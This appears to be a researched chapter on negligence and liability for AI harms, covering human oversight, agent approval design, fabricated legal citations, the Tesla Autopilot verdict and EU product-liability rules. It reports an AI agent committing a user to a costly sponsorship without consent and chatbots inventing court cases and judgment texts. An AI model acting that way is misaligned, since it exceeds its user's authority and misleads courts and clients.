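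For serious decisions, such as diagnosing a possible cancer, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This prevents the AI's suggestion from influencing their initial judgement, and any disagreement gives them a reason to look again. But the reviewers do all the work themselves, so the deployer loses most of the time the AI would have saved, which makes the method unsuitable for routine tasks such as a change of address.

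An office can plant errors to test whether reviewers are really checking. If it plants 50 in a week and reviewers catch 15, the true catch rate is probably between 19% and 44%, which is precise enough to show that something is badly wrong. Managers have to remove the planted cases before they affect a real claimant. They should use the results to change workloads rather than punish individuals, since a low score may simply mean that 43 seconds is too short.

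Rotation helps because, as Sánchez notes, vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Reviewers could spend part of each day deciding claims from scratch, which would also preserve their skills.

Managers can count how often reviewers override the system, but the count doesn't show whether the overrides are correct. The four hurried reviewers overturn 32 decisions a day, and 20 of those overrides are wrong. Their override rate is 1.6%, which looks healthy for a system with a 2% error rate. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator and acknowledges that nobody has validated them. Until someone does, a deployer should have a second person check a sample of overrides.

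The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its answers. But Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the benefits office, for example, staff could phone claimants about missing facts while the system did the calculations. Both *AutoAnalysis* findings are only correlations across experiments, so the deployer should try such changes on a small scale first.

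### Agents that ask for approval

Asking for approval too often can make it ineffective. Someone whose coding agent asks for permission 200 times a day will probably stop reading the requests, including one to delete a database. The deployer can limit the agent's permissions so that most harmless steps need no approval, and require approval only for steps that matter.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives an example of an agent that should have asked its user before acting. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

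Yao proposes a Reasonable Agent Standard, which would require agents to be designed so that they describe any high-risk action and wait for a person to agree before taking it. High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect other people, involve significant money or have legal consequences. An agent would also have to show how uncertain it was, check periodically that it was still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody could secretly alter. Some coding agents already ask before they run commands or use the network. Yao points out that these checks address technical risks, and says an agent should also ask before it makes a financial commitment or publishes an accusation.

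The standard is aimed mainly at developers, but a deployer can apply the same idea when configuring an agent. A useful approval request is "Agree to pay 24,000 francs for a sponsorship?" rather than "Allow the agent to send a message?" The agent should treat silence as a refusal, because the user may be asleep.

Users can switch confirmations off. In Yao's view, a user who does so knowingly may bear more of the blame for what follows, but permission to send replies automatically wouldn't cover inventing defamatory claims about a stranger.

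Yao argues that courts could apply the standard easily because they can see whether an agent has these features. That is an advantage over judging the quality of its output. But a confirmation screen doesn't prove that anyone reads it, and Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmation requests and that researchers still need to test this. A deployer can run a simple test in a safe environment by having the agent request approval for something plainly wrong and counting how many staff approve it.

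### Green's criticism of oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies from around the world and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency and its supplier blame a junior official when the algorithm causes harm.

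At the benefits office, for example, a wrong decision could leave a family without money. The file would record that a named reviewer approved the decision, but it might not record that the reviewer had 43 seconds to check it.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green opposes both relying on algorithms alone and banning them altogether.

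One reply is that Green's criticism covers only part of oversight. Green means a person judging each decision as it is made, while Gaube and colleagues also include people who monitor patterns over weeks and can have the system redesigned. Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that poor oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they see this as a reason to design the work, the technology and the organisation together, not as proof that oversight must fail. The cancer-screening trial supports their view, because its radiologists worked well with AI on a task whose output they could check.

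The AI Act also addresses part of the second flaw. Under the European Commission's guidance, described in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in its decisions. A developer therefore can't avoid its other duties, such as managing risks and testing accuracy, by having a person approve each output.

These replies don't justify a policy that requires only a human signature. Green is right that a deployer should have evidence that its oversight works, and planting errors is an easy way to get some. Public approval makes more sense for a government agency than for a shop that uses AI to sort returns, but both need that evidence. A benefits office that knows its reviewers miss 70% of planted errors can't reasonably present their approval as a safeguard. If it leaves their workload unchanged, the carelessness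 is mainly the office's.

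## Users: checking outputs and keeping to the intended use

Most users can decide whether to rely on an output, what to put into the system, what to authorise it to do, and whether to stop using it when errors appear. For example, an accountant who asks a chatbot how to tax a client's bonus can look up the rule before relying on the answer, leave out the client's name and refuse to let the system file the return. If the chatbot cites a repealed rule, the accountant can stop using it and recheck its earlier answers.

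What users type into a chatbot can also hurt them. According to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. Someone who tells a chatbot about weaknesses in their lawsuit may therefore have to show that conversation to the other side.

Users usually can't know how often the system gets similar questions wrong, whether its training data includes this year's rules, or whether the supplier has recently changed the model. They see only their own cases and may never learn that an answer was wrong. Keeping to the intended use is one of the easiest precautions they can take, and it matters because the developer's tests may not cover other uses. For example, a radiologist who uses a tool designed for adult scans on a child's scan has no error rate to go by.

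### The professional standard

English courts judge professionals' use of AI by the *Bolam* test, as they do the rest of their work. Mandagere sets out the failings that the UKJT drafters identify for lawyers:

- using a system for client work without investigating it first;
- not understanding it well enough to explain how it helps the client;
- not testing whether it suits the task;
- putting confidential or privileged information into an insecure system;
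- using it to assess a claim's prospects without telling the client;
- passing on its output without review, or ignoring its likely errors and biases.

Several of these failings occur before the lawyer has any output to check. A solicitor who pastes a client's secrets into an insecure chatbot to get a summary is still likely to be in breach, even if they correct every mistake in it. Telling the client that AI was used doesn't excuse careless work.

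The drafters also warn that professionals "could be liable for failing to use AI" when a competent colleague would have used it, as Mishcon de Reya quotes them. Their example is a solicitor in a large commercial case who fails to advise the client to consider an AI tool for reviewing many documents. Suppose there are 500,000 documents and a junior lawyer can read 50 an hour. Reading them all would take 10,000 hours, or £1m at £100 an hour. If software could reliably narrow them down to 50,000 for the lawyer to read, the client would save £900,000, less the cost of the software.

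This example is fairly safe, because English courts approved software-assisted document review in 2016. Claims over newer tools will be harder to win. A doctor who works without AI has a good defence under the *Bolam* test as long as a responsible body of doctors also works without it and can justify that logically. Refusing to use an AI tool will probably become negligent only after most of the profession has adopted it and the remaining objections look unreasonable.

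### Invented legal citations

The best-documented failure by professional users is citing court cases that don't exist. Chatbots can produce a convincing case name, date and quotation whether or not the case is real.

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim in New York against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six invented decisions. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also invented. Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

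England's High Court dealt with two cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. She denied using AI to find them, but the court concluded that she had either invented them deliberately or used AI and lied about it. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done using AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who cite fake cases risk contempt proceedings. The solicitor's case is a warning to other professionals because he was responsible for checking the AI's output even though his client had used it.

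Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill AI, a legal data company, so it had grown by about five a day. American cases made up 1,492 of that total. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. People representing themselves account for more entries than lawyers do.

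Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The total leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and includes cases that ended with a warning. It can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fake citations, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Some of the increase probably reflects wider use of AI and more suspicious judges.

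Penalties vary widely. Vaquill AI puts the median payment in American cases involving lawyers at $3,000 and the largest at $110,204, though these figures mix fines with the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, saying that an earlier admission might have led to a lighter penalty. In Ontario that month, a lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator C$31,150 in costs. An expert told Law Times that this was a Canadian record (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case.

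These are penalties for misusing the court process, not findings of negligence. A client who sued the lawyer would have little trouble proving breach but would also have to show that the fake citations caused a loss, for example that the client would have won the case without them. The harm can be worse than losing a claim for money. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT generated false police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

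### How much checking is enough

The American Bar Association's guidance makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, but doesn't specify an amount. A practical rule is to check more carefully when the stakes are higher or when an error would be harder to spot or undo.

| Output | Stakes | Spotting an error | Undoing it | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email arranging a meeting | Low | Easy, since the sender knows the details | Easy | Read it once |
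| Legal filing | High | Hard, since a fake case looks real | Hard | Open and read every cited case |
| Drug dose | Possibly fatal | Hard if only a decimal point is wrong | Often impossible | Work out the dose separately from an official drug guide |

An example with invented figures shows how the Hand formula applies to checking citations. Suppose each of ten citations in a filing has a 1% chance of being fake. The chance that at least one is fake is nearly 10%. If a filing with any fake citations costs the client and lawyer an average of $20,000, the expected harm is about $1,900. Reading the relevant part of each case for five minutes costs $250 in total at $300 an hour. That is far less than the expected harm, so the lawyer clearly has to do it.

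Suppose a wrong drug dose causes an average of $300,000 of harm and a nurse can check the dose for $3. The check is worth making if it prevents a wrong dose more than once in every 100,000 checks. If an email has a 1% chance of giving the wrong time and wasting $20, the expected harm is 20 cents, which justifies a quick look but not a five-minute investigation. An email that tells a patient to stop taking a medicine needs the same care as the drug dose, however routine it looks.

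The check also has to be independent of the AI. When the lawyers in *Mata* asked ChatGPT for the text of the cases it had invented, it made up the text too. The check has to cover what each case says as well, because looking up a case's name won't reveal that it has been misrepresented. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresentations of case law in addition to the fabrications. Output from specialist legal tools also needs checking. In a 2026 case in which a lawyer had used one, a federal appeals court warned that errors remain a risk even with products from trusted suppliers.

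### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The maker of a system may be liable even when the user is plainly careless. The leading example is a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts.

George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot only assists a driver, who must keep watching the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit and taking the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

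McGee's carelessness was not in dispute. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that stopping at signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", each of which disabled Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. One came on the same trip as the crash.

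The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have foreseen such behaviour and done more to prevent it. Tesla wrote in the manual that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but it let drivers use Autosteer on ordinary two-lane roads like this one. A driver could also cancel a strikeout by putting the car into park and back into drive, as McGee often did. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee about them or brake.

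They also blamed Tesla's marketing. Tesla had stated in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, the chief executive, had predicted in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. This part of the case was weaker because there was no evidence that McGee had seen or heard either statement, though he said he had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving it hands-free.

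The jury heard product liability claims of defective design and failure to warn, so its verdict wasn't a finding of negligence. But product liability and negligence overlap considerably. One of Florida's tests for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, Fintool reports. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129m, which made Tesla's share about $43m. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides this into $19.5m for Benavides's estate and $23.1m for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200m in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to $243m. McGee had settled separately, and Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60m. The verdict was the first to find Autopilot defective, according to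 Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that Florida law either bars punitive damages in this case or caps them at about $128m, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August. Other cases may produce few rulings. In September, Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash into a parked fire engine before a jury could hear it (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026).

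Business and insurance groups make the best case for Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in the appeal. They argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs wanted software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, cameras that watched the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None of these was standard in the industry, and the last could have made cars brake for obstacles that weren't there and get hit from behind. The groups fear that if juries punish a company for adding one safety feature without others, companies will add none.

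The argument about braking is good, but it works less well for blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, since Tesla itself had decided that Autosteer shouldn't be used there. The easiest precaution may have been a longer wait after each strikeout. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that one of the plaintiffs' experts thought this would have prevented the crash. It would have needed little more than a software change, and Tesla already had a record of McGee's strikeouts.

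Causation is the harder issue for the plaintiffs. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, as other drivers have done at that junction. A jury could still reasonably conclude that he was more willing to look away because he thought the car would stop for obstacles.

Who was hurt also matters. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides and Angulo had not used Autopilot, and McGee's carelessness was no reason to deny them compensation for Tesla's part in the crash.

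### When the careless user is the one harmed

English courts reduce a claimant's damages for contributory negligence if the claimant's carelessness contributed to the harm. Pinsent Masons reports that this reduces the other side's liability for AI harms but does not remove it. Its examples of such carelessness are ignoring warnings and failing to step in when errors emerge.

The UKJT drafters illustrate the rule with an AI system that suggests a driving route across soft, tidal sands. A private motorist knows of the danger, drives across anyway and gets stuck. If the motorist claims the cost of recovering the car, the drafters think a court should reduce the damages. The motorist's knowledge is essential here, because a visitor who followed the same route at night without knowing that it crossed a beach would have done nothing obviously careless.

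Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that commercial users are more likely than non-commercial ones to be found contributorily negligent. The difference is reasonable because a delivery company that sends vans along that coast every day can take more precautions than a tourist who makes the trip once and has only the app. The company can look up the tides once, train its drivers and spread the cost over thousands of trips. It can also compare what happened on those trips and ask the supplier about errors.

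Business users vary in expertise, however. A hairdresser who asks a chatbot to draft an employment contract may know no more about employment law than a consumer does, and a court should take that into account. The drafters also think an employer could be vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong, if an employee misuses AI and causes harm.

This gentler treatment mainly concerns harm consumers cause themselves. The ordinary standard applies to consumers who endanger other people. The jury gave McGee two-thirds of the blame even though he was a consumer.

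### Errors that a careful user can't detect

McGee could have seen the stop sign, and the lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up their cases. But *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) discusses tools whose errors no user could catch. Many AI systems are valuable because they find patterns that people can't see, so people often can't tell when a pattern is wrong. A user isn't negligent for harm that more care wouldn't have prevented, so the injured person may have no claim against the user.

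Suppose a tool examines heart tracings and clears 1,000 emergency patients to go home. Five of them have heart attacks within a month. The doctor could not tell their tracings from the other 995. A doctor who distrusted the tool and kept 20 patients in at random would have had only about a one in ten chance of catching any of the five, and keeping everyone in would have made the tool pointless.

Suppose also that doctors working alone would have sent home 15 patients who went on to have heart attacks. The tool has then spared ten people. But some of those 15 might have been able to show that a doctor had misread a tracing, whereas the five sent home when the tool was used have no careless doctor to sue. Selbst's central worry is that AI may reduce injuries while leaving more of the remaining victims uncompensated.

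Selbst identifies three further problems. People have limited attention and reaction times when they work with machines, AI brings new security weaknesses into decisions that didn't previously involve software, and its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Courts normally learn from experience what reasonable use of a new technology looks like. Selbst doubts this will happen quickly with AI, because companies keep their systems secret, the systems change fast, and their performance depends on where people use them.

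Selbst objects to replacing negligence with product liability for every such injury, because professionals could then escape their duties by "buying a fancier computer". Selbst would prefer legislation that at least requires AI to be interpretable and transparent, and thinks other forms of regulation may be better at preventing uncompensated losses.

The argument is convincing for tools like the heart monitor, but the user's care begins before the output appears. A doctor who used the tool without asking whether anyone had tested it, or used it on a type of patient its maker had excluded, could be negligent even if the doctor couldn't have seen the error. Interpretability may also help less than Selbst hopes, since the evidence on explanations is mixed.

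If a doctor can't detect an error from a single case, the precautions have to come from people who can see many cases. The developer can measure how many cleared patients later have heart attacks and publish the figure. The hospital can follow up its own patients and investigate if the rate rises from five in 1,000 to twelve. Neither can rely on an instruction that "a doctor must review every result", because the doctor's review can't find this kind of error. If the developer and the hospital both do everything they should, patients who are still harmed will need product liability or a no-fault scheme to get compensation.

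## Dividing responsibility and proving that care was taken

Companies that build and deploy AI usually agree by contract who will pay if it causes harm. The people it injures have not signed that contract, so a court may have to divide the loss. Each party will then need evidence of what it did and why.

### What contracts can settle

The hospital's contract for its scan-reading tool might include these terms:

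| Term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Gives the buyer a claim if a promise about the product is untrue | "Finds at least 90% of small tumours on adult scans" |
| Indemnity | Makes one party cover the other's losses | The software company repays the hospital for claims caused by a faulty update |
| Liability cap | Limits what one party can recover from the other | No more than one year's fees, or $200,000 |
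| Audit and log access | Lets one party check the other's work | The hospital can see test results and get the logs after an incident |

The contract should also name who validates the tool, who approves updates and who receives alerts. Otherwise each side may assume the other is handling these tasks.

According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a foundation model developer may try to exclude liability for how a customer deploys its model, leaving the customer to test and oversee it. That is reasonable for faults the customer can find, but not for faults only the developer can find. Suppose a $50,000 fix would prevent $200,000 of expected harm, and the contract puts 90% of that harm on the customer. The developer would spend $50,000 to save itself $20,000, so it has no financial reason to make the fix. The customer would be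 willing to pay for it, but probably doesn't know the fault exists.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, complains that frontier developers routinely shift liability to businesses that can do little to test the models. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would void any contract term that requires another company in the supply chain to indemnify the developer for liability under the bill.

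These terms don't bind the patient. If the patient wins $1m from the hospital and the software company is entirely at fault, the hospital can recover only $200,000 from the company under the cap and must bear the other $800,000. The patient could also sue the company directly for the full amount, because the cap limits only what the hospital can claim.

Colorado's ban on contract terms that shift liability for discrimination doesn't cover other commercial terms, so the Denver retailer and the Toronto company can still cap the refund for a CV-ranking tool that doesn't work. Either can also insure itself against discrimination claims. Goodwin expects the law to encourage developers to define their tools' intended uses clearly in their contracts.

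### Dividing a $1m loss

Suppose a late diagnosis costs the patient $1m. The patient had missed a follow-up appointment, and a jury puts 10% of the fault on the patient, 30% on the software company and 60% on the hospital. In most American states the patient can recover $900,000. In a few, including Maryland and North Carolina, any fault by the claimant can defeat a negligence claim.

If both defendants can pay, the company ends up paying $300,000 and the hospital $600,000. If the hospital is insolvent, the result depends on the state's rule.

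| Rule | Company pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Reallocation | $750,000 | $750,000 |

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $900,000 from either defendant, which can then claim a contribution from the other. That claim is worth nothing if the other defendant is insolvent. Some states instead reallocate the insolvent defendant's $600,000 share among everyone else at fault, including the patient. The company's fault is three times the patient's, so the company pays another $450,000 and the patient bears $150,000.

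Florida mostly uses several liability, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in *Benavides*. English law generally uses joint and several liability. Mills & Reeve notes that an NHS Trust's claim for a contribution from an AI developer would fall under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Colorado's new Act creates no joint and several liability for discrimination beyond what existing law permits, though Goodwin reads it as ruling out such liability.

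The choice of rule matters most when some parties can't pay. If one hospital in ten is insolvent, joint and several liability raises the company's average payment on a claim like this from $300,000 to $360,000. If half the customers are start-ups with no money, the average rises to $600,000. The company then has a good reason to ask about customers' insurance, check how they use the tool and refuse the reckless ones. Under several liability it has much less reason to do so, because a customer's insolvency costs it nothing.

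Joint and several liability can also deter useful sales. A developer may refuse to serve a small clinic that uses the tool carefully but has little insurance. The rule also doesn't make the insolvent party more careful, since that party won't pay under either rule. Joint and several liability still seems better for dangerous systems whose developer can easily supervise customers, because it protects victims and rewards supervision. The case for it is weaker when a small supplier has no practical way to check a large hospital.

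### Causation when several parties failed

More than one failure can pass the "but for" test. Suppose the tool would have flagged the tumour if the software company had tested it better, and the radiologist would have seen the tumour if they had looked at the scan properly. The patient would have avoided the harm if either had taken care, so each failure is a cause. The company can't escape responsibility merely because the radiologist should have caught its mistake.

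The test gives a worse answer when several small failures combine. Suppose five data suppliers each carelessly mislabel 3% of a tool's training scans, and the tool becomes dangerous once more than 10% are wrong. Together they mislabel 15%. If any one supplier had been careful, 12% would still have been wrong, so each can truthfully argue that its carelessness made no difference.

English courts can solve this by asking whether each breach made a **material contribution** to the damage. Mishcon de Reya reports that courts already do this in some industrial disease and clinical negligence claims, and that the UK Supreme Court has recently endorsed the principle more generally. It also reports that the UKJT drafters see "no reason in principle" why the same approach couldn't apply to AI. All five suppliers could then be liable.

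A different exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists couldn't establish which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. According to Mandagere, the UKJT drafters suggest that courts might take a similar approach to AI because of its opacity.

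Courts should be slow to do so, because experts can often repeat what an AI system did, but nobody could repeat a worker's exposure to asbestos. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait until morning, and the developer had carelessly left out an instruction to refer such patients to the emergency department. An expert could add the instruction and run the same conversation 200 times. If the chatbot refers the patient in 170 of those runs, the missing instruction probably made the difference. The patient would still have to show that they would have followed the advice and that earlier treatment would have helped.

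This experiment requires the original conversation, the exact model version and its settings. If nobody kept them, an English court may resolve some of the doubt in the patient's favour. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ship worker's employer had failed to measure noise levels on its vessels, which made it harder to prove that noise had damaged his hearing. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically when the defendant's breach of duty has made the claim hard to prove.

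The UKJT draft would apply this principle, for example, when an application developer should have recorded a system's inputs but didn't, or when a professional should have written down why an output seemed reliable. But a missing log doesn't always help the claimant. A hospital doesn't breach its duty by failing to store a file that no reasonable hospital would have stored.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

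A developer might also argue that the model's own decision broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Commenting on the draft Legal Statement, APIL, a British association of injury lawyers, warned of a "justice gap" in which injured people might have no one to sue if courts accepted that something an AI system had learned for itself could break the chain. The UKJT compares autonomous AI to a child, whose acts usually don't break the chain, even when they are deliberate.

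California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this defence. As an example of an attempt, it cited Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

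TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The final law expressly allows such evidence, so a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, or that a customer's changes caused it.

Under AB 316, claimants must still prove the same elements as before. The law's main benefit is that it stops defendants from treating a machine as a separate wrongdoer. That could matter when juries divide fault, because nobody would pay the share assigned to "the AI".

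### Records that show care

Dated records are a careful company's best protection against hindsight. A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to AI disputes, which makes record-keeping an important safeguard. A hospital that adopts the scan-reading tool could keep these:

| Record | Useful content |
|---|---|
| Risks considered | "The tool finds only 70% of small tumours in scarred lungs. We scan about 400 such patients a year" |
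| Tests run | Version, settings, number of scans and all results, including bad ones |
| Options rejected | "A second reader for every scan would cost $400,000 a year and find about two more tumours. We will use one for scarred lungs only" |
| Approvals | Who agreed, when, and which results they had seen |
| Incidents | What happened, when staff learned of it and what they did |
| Changes | New versions, thresholds and scanners, with the results of retesting |

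When organisations document their precautions, they probably most often leave out the ones they considered and rejected. A record of a rejected precaution can show that someone compared its burden with the harm it would prevent, as the Hand formula requires. It also shows that the organisation knew of the danger, so it helps the organisation only if the reasons for rejecting the precaution were good.

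Colorado's three-year minimum for keeping records may be too short for a negligence defence. A scan could be two years old when a patient learns of a missed tumour, and the lawsuit may come years later. A hospital should keep the records for as long as a patient can sue, and stop automatic deletion as soon as there is a serious incident.

Paperwork that describes care nobody took can become evidence against the organization that produced it. Suppose a hospital's policy requires a radiologist to examine every scan independently, but the system's log contains 300 approvals in one hour, or 12 seconds per scan. Together, the policy and the log prove that the hospital knew a proper review was necessary and that nobody did one. The same goes for a risk assessment copied from another product, or an approval signed after the launch and dated before it. Backdating a document could also turn a negligence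 claim into an accusation of fraud.

A manager can guard against this by comparing a few records with the underlying data each month. If a form records a test on 500 scans, those scans and their results should exist.

### Easing the claimant's burden

Good records don't help a patient who can't get them or can't afford an expert to interpret them. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the **malfunction doctrine** from product liability to negligence law, which would address part of this problem. A claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behavior closely resembled a human's crime or intentional tort, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

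An example with invented figures shows why some malfunctions are good evidence of carelessness. Suppose one developer in ten is careless. A careless developer's agent steals a customer's money once in 10,000 uses, and a careful developer's agent does so once in a million. If an agent steals from a customer, the chance that its developer was careless is

(0.1 × 1/10,000) ÷ (0.1 × 1/10,000 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 92%

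Suppose careless developers' tools miss 12% of small tumours and careful developers' tools miss 8%. After a single miss, the chance that the developer was careless is only about 14%. The doctrine therefore works well for shocking behaviour, but a patient whose tumour was missed would still need test results or statistics to show that the developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan also wants courts to extend the duty of care to some purely economic and emotional harm, when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. Without that change, the usual barrier to claims for pure economic loss might stop a customer from suing over an AI agent that emptied their bank account.

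The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes further. It covers products, including software, that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It works through national laws, which Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* described many member states as slow to pass.

A claimant under the Directive must prove a defect, damage and causation, but not carelessness. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the evidence is millions of lines of logs.

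The court must presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

A court must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If proving a defect or causation would be excessively difficult, perhaps because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that the defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

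The last presumption will probably help more in some countries than others. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so a rule that accepts likelihood lowers the standard of proof. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the rule may add little there.

Under the Directive, the patient with the missed tumour would most naturally sue the software company. A hospital that only uses the tool isn't its manufacturer, so a claim against the hospital would still depend on ordinary national law. The company couldn't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, or reduce that amount because the radiologist was also careless. It could escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

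The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A rejected job applicant or a retailer with disappointing sales would need another kind of claim. Several makers can be jointly and severally liable, but a manufacturer that includes a small firm's software in its product can agree not to reclaim its losses from that firm. This helps start-ups find customers without reducing what the victim can claim.

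### Whether liability discourages investigation

Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own risks, and jurors may add to this problem. In experiments by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish companies that had weighed lives against costs, even when the analysis was sound.

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of containing a fault that would cause $100m of harm. A $1m test would reveal the fault, and fixing it would cost $20m. Testing the model, and repairing it if necessary, would cost $3m on average and prevent $10m of expected harm, so reasonable care requires it.

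Suppose, though, that victims of an untested model would win only one case in five, because they would struggle to prove what a test would have revealed. A developer that skipped the test would then pay an average of $2m in damages, which is less than the test would cost. If victims would win nine cases in ten, the average would rise to $9m and the developer would test.

The danger therefore comes mainly from courts that accept ignorance as a defence. One remedy is to count missing evidence against the party that should have produced it. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require frontier developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and would let courts draw an adverse inference against developers that couldn't produce them. Such a rule works only if the law is clear about which tests a developer should have run, since a developer can't produce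 the results of a test it never considered.

Ramakrishnan doesn't think changes to liability rules can solve the problem, and would instead rely on outside checks before any harm occurs. A developer that must run a test anyway gains nothing by preferring not to know the result. But regulators would need to understand new models nearly as well as the companies that build them.

**Protected reporting** would instead reduce the legal risk of admitting mistakes. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and a report can spare them a penalty for an unintentional violation. A 2005 federal law keeps many hospital safety reports out of malpractice suits. For AI, the protection should cover the report but not the underlying logs and test results. Otherwise a company could hide the evidence of an injury by attaching it to a report.

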